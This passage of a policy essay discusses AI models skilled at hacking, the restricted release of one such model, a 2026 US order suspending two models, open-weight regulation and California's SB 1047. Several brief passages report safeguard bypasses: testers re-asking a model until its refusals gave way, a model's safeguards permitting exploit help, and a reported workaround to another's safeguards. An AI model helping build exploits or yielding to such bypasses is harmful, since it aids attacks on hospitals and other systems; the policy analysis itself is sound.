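Their evidence comes from earlier technologies. When the first internet worms spread, teenagers could bring down large shopping sites and search engines. Companies responded by building safer browsers and operating systems, releasing patches faster and paying outsiders to report bugs, while governments left computers unrestricted. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

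The closest comparison is *fuzzers*, programs that feed other programs millions of random inputs and watch for crashes. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download one. Kapoor and Narayanan say defenders gained more from fuzzers than attackers did, partly because defenders know their own systems better and can test them more deeply.

Carlini and colleagues use the same example and also expect language models to favour defenders in the long run. But when a fuzzer finds a crash, a skilled person still has to do the hard part of turning it into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview can do both. It also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Fuzzers are therefore good evidence that a public tool can help defenders, but weaker evidence that releasing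 Mythos Preview in April would have been safe.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. The disagreement is more about what governments should do next. Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities is strong, since Anthropic was trying to build a model that was better at programming and got one that was also an expert at hacking. This seems to mean that companies should test models thoroughly before release, but it doesn't show that a government could keep such an ability scarce for years afterwards.

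### Who loses when a company restricts access

The security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks that restricting models hurts defenders most. This is plausible, because criminals ignore the terms of use that a hospital's security team follows. Criminals can also use open-weight models, whose refusals are easy to get past. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers just asked again a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

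Open models can help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against an attack this year. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders such as hospitals, which can't change their tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

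For Mythos Preview, Saxe's argument was weaker in April than it is now. As far as anyone outside the labs knows, criminals had nothing as good in April, so the restriction kept the model from them as well as from many defenders. Defenders without access also had decent substitutes. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a security product built on a public model, customers used that model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. The argument gets stronger as open models catch up, because restricting closed models then increasingly limits only people who follow the rules.

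Z.AI's own delay was much shorter. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, about as long as it takes to patch one serious bug, because the model was good at exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits. A company that plans to publish weights can't restrict access this way permanently, so it has to choose a release date, and nobody has a good rule for choosing one.

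### Patches as instructions for an attack

Even a successful search for flaws endangers anyone who is slow to update, because a patch shows where the flaw was. An attacker can compare the old code with the new and then attack people who still run the old version. This used to take rare expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits from 8 of them without help. It also turned 8 of 21 patches for the core of Windows into complete attacks, although Microsoft keeps that source code secret.

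Open-weight models can now do some of this. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that Mozilla had published in its source code but not yet sent to users. Each exploit needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000. Withholding Mythos Preview therefore no longer protects anyone from this kind of attack, and each flaw that Glasswing's partners fix can increase the danger to people who haven't installed the patch.

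Most people's browsers update themselves within days. A hospital scanner may run an old version of Windows for a decade, because the hospital can't take it out of service, needs the manufacturer's approval to change anything, or bought it from a manufacturer that no longer exists.

The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Windows and kept an exploit for it secret. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. In May, criminals used it in a worm called WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Those trusts had had two months to install the patch, and Britain's National Audit Office later concluded that they could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps.

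WannaCry counts against relying on secrecy, because one of the best-guarded organisations in the world lost control of the tool. It also counts against assuming that systems are safe once a flaw has been found and fixed. Glasswing does little directly for the hospitals that were slow to install the patch in 2017. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, which can't afford it themselves, and to extend rewards for reporting bugs beyond technology companies' products. Anthropic recommends defences that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed logs. It also promises in *Expanding Project Glasswing* to gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

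Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments have done so little because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and the US federal government is bad at all of these. Restricting a few companies is simpler, which explains the appeal of restrictions. But the government's weakness is also a problem for their own proposal, because if a government can't organise help for its hospitals within seven months, it is reasonable to want more time.

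### Whether attacks have increased

If withholding Mythos Preview prevented much harm, attacks should rise once criminals get a comparable model. There doesn't seem to be any public data that could show this yet. GLM-5.3's weights came out only around the end of August, and by the available estimates it was still less capable than Mythos Preview. Victims rarely know which tools an attacker used, and many don't disclose the attack. Police statistics also mix break-ins that exploit software flaws with the far more common frauds that begin with an email.

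Individual cases show that attackers use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed because it hosted the model, and it closed the accounts. Nobody could have noticed the misuse if the group had used an open-weight model.

The tests don't settle the question either. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, but the simulated company has no staff trying to stop the intruder. It would be more informative to track whether the time between a patch and the first real attack shortened after August. A shorter interval would support those who wanted to withhold these models for longer. If it stayed the same, Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly say the alarm had been excessive, at least for models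 of GLM-5.3's ability.

### Measuring resilience

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found little concrete evidence on which resilience measures work, so a government could spend a great deal on them without knowing whether it was any safer.

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) assesses a country's resilience with three groups of indicators. *Vulnerability* covers background conditions, such as how much the country relies on digital services. *Coping capacity* is what the country can do right after an attack, which depends on things like the number of security professionals. *Adaptive capacity* covers longer-term preparation, such as training and security standards.

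They applied the framework to Australia and produced several suggestions but no score. Without a defined target or comparable results for other countries, they couldn't say whether Australia was resilient enough. They could use detailed figures from an existing international index for biological risks, but found no index for computer security whose detailed figures they could use.

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapted the framework to companies that sell AI agents and tested it on 21 public Microsoft documents. Microsoft disclosed most about resilience measures that fit its products, such as security tools and ways to identify agents. It disclosed less about compensating people its agents harm and about duties to shut an agent down in an emergency. The method measures what a company publishes rather than what it does. The researchers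 also warn that companies already use "resilience" to argue against regulation, and that the word can shift responsibility onto the people who have to cope.

For now, a more useful measure might be a narrower one, such as the rate at which organisations install patches, which Gandhi and colleagues list as a possible indicator of coping capacity. A health ministry could measure how many weeks its hospitals take to install an urgent patch and compare that with the days an attacker now needs to turn the patch into an exploit, at a cost of about $1,000.

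## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos Preview when it withheld the model in April 2026. In June, the US government took over part of that decision for Anthropic's next two models. The episode is now a leading example for people who object that capability limits give too much power to whoever sets them. They can accept that a model is dangerous and still fear what a government or company will do with the power to switch it off.

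### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security. One part, on resilience, gave officials 30 days to set up a clearing house for finding and patching software flaws, and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

The rest of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dealt with new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use classified tests to decide which models were skilled enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing them. A developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other partners got it, and work with officials to choose those partners. One clause rules out reading any of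 this as authority for compulsory licensing.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards against hacking and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few Project Glasswing partners.

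At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get an export licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Willison (2026) posted the log of a script that had been testing his access to Fable 5 about once a minute. His access ended at 9:59 pm.

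Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter was prompted by Amazon researchers' report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The finding alarmed officials, but Anthropic considered it minor. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026).

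Anthropic replied the same night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company objected that the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted Congress to set up a process for this with clear rules, based on technical facts. Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

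On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a safeguard that also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It had promised the government early access to important new models, quick warnings about misuse, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in writing a common industry standard. Anthropic calls these promises commitments rather than conditions, but Lutnick cited its promise to cooperate on releases when he eased the ban.

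### How a voluntary review became hard to refuse

OpenAI accepted a similar limit without an order. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that by 25 June two White House offices had asked the company to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government approved. The US government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. The next day OpenAI announced a limited preview "at their request". Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) puts the number of companies in the preview at about 20. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

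*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that these steps add up to licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, makes the same argument about the June order itself. Lutnick's own wording supports this argument. After the ban ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

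Companies often refuse government requests, so whether a request amounts to a licence depends on what happens to a company that refuses. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the administration had asked Anthropic to hold the new models back, and Anthropic released them anyway. Three days later the models were taken offline. OpenAI was still legally free to refuse, but it had just seen this happen to its main rival.

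A person close to Anthropic gave Reuters a different account, saying the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. Both accounts could be true, because the June order divides the work among at least six offices, but if so, a company can't know whose approval counts.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would not publish it or disclose who had seen it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic things outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers. Large developers had read it, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers had not had a preview, and that groups on the left and right wanted the text released.

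In late September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a further agreement with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### No standard, no hearing

The strongest legal criticism of the June letter is that its restrictions were broader than its justification. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries but applied it to every foreign national.

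It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A user abroad gets answers but never receives the weights, and the Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because a rival can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States already exempt finished programs, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from them. A company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the ban a week later, which may have left the court with little to decide.

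Anthropic had no chance to answer the government's evidence before the letter took effect, and it says officials had described that evidence only verbally. The export control law of 2018 makes this possible by exempting such decisions from most of the usual rules on public notice and court review. A company challenging one therefore has to argue that officials went beyond the law or broke the Constitution.

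Unclear standards can also make companies less honest. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry that a developer who finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model will hesitate to tell a government that acts on whatever it hears. Anthropic had been unusually open about what Mythos could do. The security researcher Peter Girnus had little sympathy, writing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". He may be right about how governments behave, but a rule that punishes companies for giving warnings is bad for safety.

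### Favouritism and allies

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, after it tried to keep them from being used for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers therefore saw the June letter as punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the letter was punishment or extreme caution about national security.

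OpenAI's experience is some evidence that the order was not simply the result of a grudge against Anthropic. The public waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 and went 19 days without Fable 5, so the delays did not differ greatly. But OpenAI only had to postpone a launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product its customers were already using.

The Center for American Progress is more worried about what a president could do next. It gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while making the Democrats wait, or they could hold back one company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The center has no evidence that either has happened, but it argues that if the process were secret, nobody outside it would find out.

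Foreigners had even less say, and the ban applied equally to a British bank's security team and a Chinese intelligence officer. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British customers lost the model along with everyone else. After 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners, who had been using it to find and fix flaws. For them, the limit delayed the defensive work that was supposed to make limits less necessary.

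The damage inside the United States was less obvious. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, written for the law firm's business clients, warns that a company may have built the model into its sales software or coding tools without keeping track of where. To comply with a similar order in the future, the company would have to find every place it uses the model and work out which of its staff are foreign nationals.

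Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that if the government stays out, the companies become the gatekeepers, although their commercial interests may not match the public's. No voter chose Anthropic to decide which hospitals and banks could search their code with Mythos Preview. Customers who dislike Anthropic's choices can try another company, but they have no equal alternative when only one company has the best model for security work. The objection is therefore a good reason to put rules on anyone who restricts a model, but a weaker reason to have no restrictions.

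### Acting first and explaining afterwards

The best defence of the June letter is that some models may be too dangerous to leave available until a court can hold a hearing. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think Mythos was an easy case, because a few weeks' head start let the owners of important software fix its flaws. A model that helped people make biological weapons would be much harder to handle, since vaccines, stockpiles and disease monitoring take far longer to prepare than a software patch. If a company had already released such a model, officials would be reckless to wait for a judge. The Center for American Progress agrees that a president may need to act, and says the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

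An emergency can excuse the lack of a hearing at first, but not for more than two weeks. American courts already set such a limit, since a restraining order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and the government never published its reasons. The public knows what was in the letter because journalists obtained a copy.

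The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear power to restrict a model *temporarily*, under three constraints:

- Officials would have to disclose the restriction.
- The company could challenge it in court.
- Congress might be able to overturn it.

The centre does not say how long "temporary" should be or how a restriction would end. An automatic end date would probably help most, because the government would have to make its case again instead of waiting for someone to object. Disclosure has few drawbacks, and would at least have shown that a rule about a few countries was being stretched to cover every country. Officials could give the judge a sealed file containing any details that would help an attacker.

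Court review would help less than it might seem, because judges usually defer to the government on national security. An override by Congress would help least, because under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can't cancel an executive action without either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Trump vetoed the resolutions.

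There is little sign of a law. The centre mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation on AI, and the Speaker of the House has called agreement "elusive". Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest strengthening the government's testing centre, CAISI, in the meantime, so that officials worried about a model have an option between doing nothing and banning it.

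Courts can't easily fill the gap, because GPT-5.6 was held back by an informal request, and a company that agrees to a request has nothing to challenge in court. An article in Just Security about the June order predicted that judges would quickly block any licensing scheme that Congress hadn't authorized, which may be true of a formal scheme.

### Weights that nobody can call back

The June letter worked because Anthropic ran both models on servers it controlled. Nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to limit an open-weight model has to act before its release and assume the worst about how people will use it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that officials reviewing a hosted model can take its safeguards into account, but attackers can strip the safeguards from an open one. The standard for approving an open model might then be so high that review amounts to a ban.

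In 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, called for developers to have to prove a model safe before releasing it, as drug makers must with new drugs. He was talking about AI models in general, but few open-weight models could pass such a test if the examiners removed the safeguards first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that if officials have no better way to deal with a dangerous open model, security agencies could easily persuade them to ban it.

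The chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned to protect open models, and they largely won. The August framework exempts these models from review, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is an odd result for safety, because the government reviews the models it could later switch off but not the open ones, which it couldn't. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for reviewing both.

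There are still decent arguments for the exemption. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of advanced closed models but left out open ones. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes the administration's explanation that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks". The Trump administration scrapped the whole rule that May. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says open weights probably can't continue forever, but argues for waiting rather than banning them now, because the closed models' lead of about six months will give some warning of what is coming. The case for waiting is weaker for biology, because six months is not enough to prepare for a new disease, though it may be enough to patch a browser.

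An American ban would also leave Chinese models available. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July, and American start-ups already build on models like it. If the United States shut down its own open-weight developers, more of their users would probably switch to Chinese models. A ban on running Chinese models on American servers would be easier to enforce, but a criminal could rent a server in another country. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still help if they target the right chokepoints, though a government can no longer block the publication of a model's weights once they are out.

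China's government could stop these releases but so far has not. In a speech in July, Xi Jinping called for openness and open source, which many people took as a promise that Chinese companies would keep releasing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees because Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. He thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. For now, open models win Chinese companies attention, customers and investment, and they undercut expensive American rivals. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop the releases, since the state already watches the internet closely, but a serious cyber threat to China itself might. Washington therefore can't assume that China will hold back its models, or that it never will.

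### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment could limit any American law on open weights. Courts are especially hostile to *prior restraint*, in which the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. It is unclear whether publishing weights counts as speech.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks the First Amendment usually doesn't protect distributing weights, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights are mostly instructions for a machine. The opposite view, in another Lawfare article, is that language models are made from human expression and have a good claim to the strongest protection. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the weights themselves are probably not protected, but still treat a restriction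 on releasing open models as a prior restraint.

Rozenshtein's argument seems better for the weights alone, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn what their author thinks. But courts haven't settled the question, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, sensibly concludes that any licensing system should include free-speech protections from the start, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. In older film censorship cases, those protections included a quick decision, prompt court review and a burden of proof on the censor. Anthropic asked for much the same protections in June, for reasons unrelated to speech.

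### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States has tried to control powerful software before. In the early 1990s, strong encryption was on the same export list as tanks and missiles. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but companies needed a licence to sell the strong kind abroad. They could usually export programs with 40-bit keys, which allow only about a trillion combinations. Netscape therefore made one version of its web browser with strong encryption for Americans and another with weak encryption for everybody else. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke the weak version's encryption in eight days.

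The controls never fully stopped encryption software from going abroad. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon spread to other countries. The government investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the controls did not apply to printed books.

By 1999 a study from George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so the licensing rules were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners. Online shops also needed encryption to protect their customers' card numbers. That May, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals panel ruled that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants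 had no prompt way to get a court to review a refusal. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government gave up most of the controls in January 2000, before a new decision.

The controls probably helped American intelligence agencies for some years, because a lot of ordinary software abroad was easy to break. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys designed for export in the 1990s.

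Open-weight models resemble PGP in that anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back. But one good programmer could write an encryption program, whereas a frontier model takes a large company and a great deal of computing power, so a limit on models might hold for some months before someone else catches up. A model could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers, while encryption could only hide his messages from the police. Bernstein's free-speech argument was also much easier to make than one for weights would be, because he wanted to publish source code that other mathematicians could read.

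Girnus compared the Anthropic ban with the encryption controls and noted that earlier attempts to restrict software exports had generally failed. That is a fair warning about open weights, but it applies less to hosted models. People who disliked the encryption rules could get a copy of PGP anyway, while Fable 5's users lost access less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

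## California's SB 1047: regulating models or regulating uses

In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress for a law with clear rules for blocking an unsafe model. California's legislature had passed such a bill, Senate Bill 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill, written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have put duties on the developers of the largest models, however people later used them. Its opponents mostly argued that the law should regulate uses instead of models.

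### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also covered versions of those models retrained with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. In June 2024, the researcher Lennart Heim told TIME that no existing system would qualify.

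Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut down every copy under its control, and publish a safety plan. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. Critical harm meant any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
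- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model acting with little human supervision, if the act would be a serious crime for a person
- other harms of comparable gravity

Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count, so uplift mattered here too.

If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. This was a conditional capability limit, because a developer could often reduce the risk with design measures such as refusal training. No official had to approve a release, but the state's attorney general could sue a developer. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat could bring a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model just above the $100 million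 line, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be about $10 million.

The bill also required a yearly independent audit and a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of a safety incident. Companies that rent out computing power had to identify customers using enough of it to train a covered model.

Open-weight developers had particular reason to worry about SB 1047 because it required them to consider what other people might do with cheaply altered copies of their models, including copies without safeguards. The bill did not automatically make publishing weights illegal, since its shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled.

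### Motors, blenders and bombs

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and co-founder of Coursera, made the best-known case against the bill in an opinion piece for TIME. He wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor, and that no motor maker can guarantee that nobody will use its product to build a bomb. He thought legislators should regulate AI the same way, by targeting specific harmful applications, and he praised efforts against deepfake pornography and fake product reviews. He also feared that legal costs would discourage developers from releasing open models, which researchers need to study safety. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the California Chamber of Commerce, also favours prohibiting certain applications and punishing bad actors.

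Ng's point about guarantees doesn't apply to the bill, which required reasonable care. Russell, Yu and colleagues' *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024) stresses that a developer would owe damages only if it had failed to take that care and the attacker could not have done the same harm with a search engine or a weaker model. Ng had a stronger case that the requirements were ambiguous. Nobody had settled what reasonable care meant for a frontier model, and a jury might have had to decide with hindsight after a catastrophe.

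The supporters' main reply was about who can prevent the harm. If someone who ignores the law uses a model to cause a disaster, they asked, "what is the 'application'?" Rules for hospitals and banks work because these institutions have managers and licences to lose, which a terrorist does not. The developer may then be the last law-abiding party able to stop the attack, and if it publishes the weights, its only chance to do so is before release. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes staff at leading AI companies who considered testing for severe harms "feasible and appropriate", though OpenAI itself opposed the bill.

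The motor comparison also fits hosted models poorly, because their developers can still refuse a request, while a motor maker cannot see how a motor is used after selling it. The comparison fits open-weight models better, but waiting for a harmful application before acting is riskiest with those models.

Ng seems right about most of the harms in earlier sections. A companion app, a benefits office and a nudifier site are all identifiable applications, and a law can regulate each one regardless of which model it uses. His argument is weak for the rare disasters that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. A legislature can take a different approach to each kind of harm, and the bill's supporters said that people who deploy AI in dangerous settings should be responsible too.

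### Newsom's veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected to how the bill chose its targets. He wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

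Senator Wiener complained in a statement that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. But the two criticisms are compatible. If size is a poor sign of danger, a rule based on size will miss some dangerous small models and burden some harmless uses of large ones. The remedy for missing small models would have been a broader law, but Newsom's veto left California with no law on catastrophic risk for another year.

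### Counting operations

SB 1047's line of 10²⁶ operations is a compute threshold. Engineers estimate the training computation for a typical language model with a simple formula:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The parameters are the model's weights. For each token of text, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and then only those count.)

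Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but doubling the parameters would put the model above it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Over 10²⁵ (EU)? | Over 10²⁶ (SB 1047)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 10 trillion | 6 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| 200 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
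| 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 40 billion (Evo 2) | 9 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

The DNA model Evo 2 falls below both thresholds, and MegaSyn, the drug-design model that ran on a laptop, falls even further below them. A law can set a lower threshold for such models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set one of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and training Evo 2 took about 20 times that many. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

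A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two thirds a year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in two years. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at the RAND Corporation, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed for one level of performance on standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. The training computation may have fallen by less, because a developer can train a small model for longer. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its compute threshold from 2027. But the $100 million minimum training cost would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation, so the agency could never have extended the law to a dangerous model that was cheap to train.

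A model can also perform better with more computation after training. A user can let it reason for longer or run many copies at once, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A threshold on training computation doesn't count this later computation, so a model just below the threshold may outperform one above it.

Lowering the computing threshold far enough to catch small models would also catch common business and scientific work. Puri estimated that ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars, would be enough to run a disinformation campaign, a voice-cloning fraud or a similar scheme with small open models. Common business and scientific work, such as predicting the structure of proteins, needed more computing power.

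Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute thresholds as a first filter, to decide which models deserve a closer look. Defenders of the thresholds don't claim that they measure danger. Developers can estimate how much computation they will use before training starts, when there is no model to test yet. The figure is hard to fake, and it rises with the cost of training, so the filter spares universities and small companies. Dangerous abilities also tend to appear first in the most expensive models, as advanced hacking did with Mythos Preview.

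This defence seems right only for the first appearance of an ability, before cheaper models catch up.

A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposes regulating the large companies that build frontier models instead of the models or their uses, much as American law treats banks and insurers. Michigan's pending bill takes a similar approach, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. The Michigan bill has no compute threshold and would cover anyone who spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

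### What became law

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to write a report. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) laid out principles for new laws without backing any bill. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the report's emphasis on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts later fine-tuning towards it as well as the original training. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. They must publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk for the state, and protect whistleblowers. They must also say whether they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The law has no shutdown requirement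 and doesn't ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the maximum penalty is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

New York's RAISE Act had a similar outcome. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after negotiations that removed a ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that the final law also dropped mandatory outside evaluation. Illinois has since passed a law that requires such evaluation.

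The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models. The original 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with uses. It banned a few, put strict duties on high-risk ones such as deciding who gets welfare benefits, and required disclosure for some others. ChatGPT became popular while the law was still being negotiated, and because a general model did not fit a list of uses, legislators added a separate part for general-purpose models. Developers of these models must provide documentation, with some exemptions for open models, and must also test for and reduce serious dangers if their models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate a smaller model, which partly addresses Newsom's objection.

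| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
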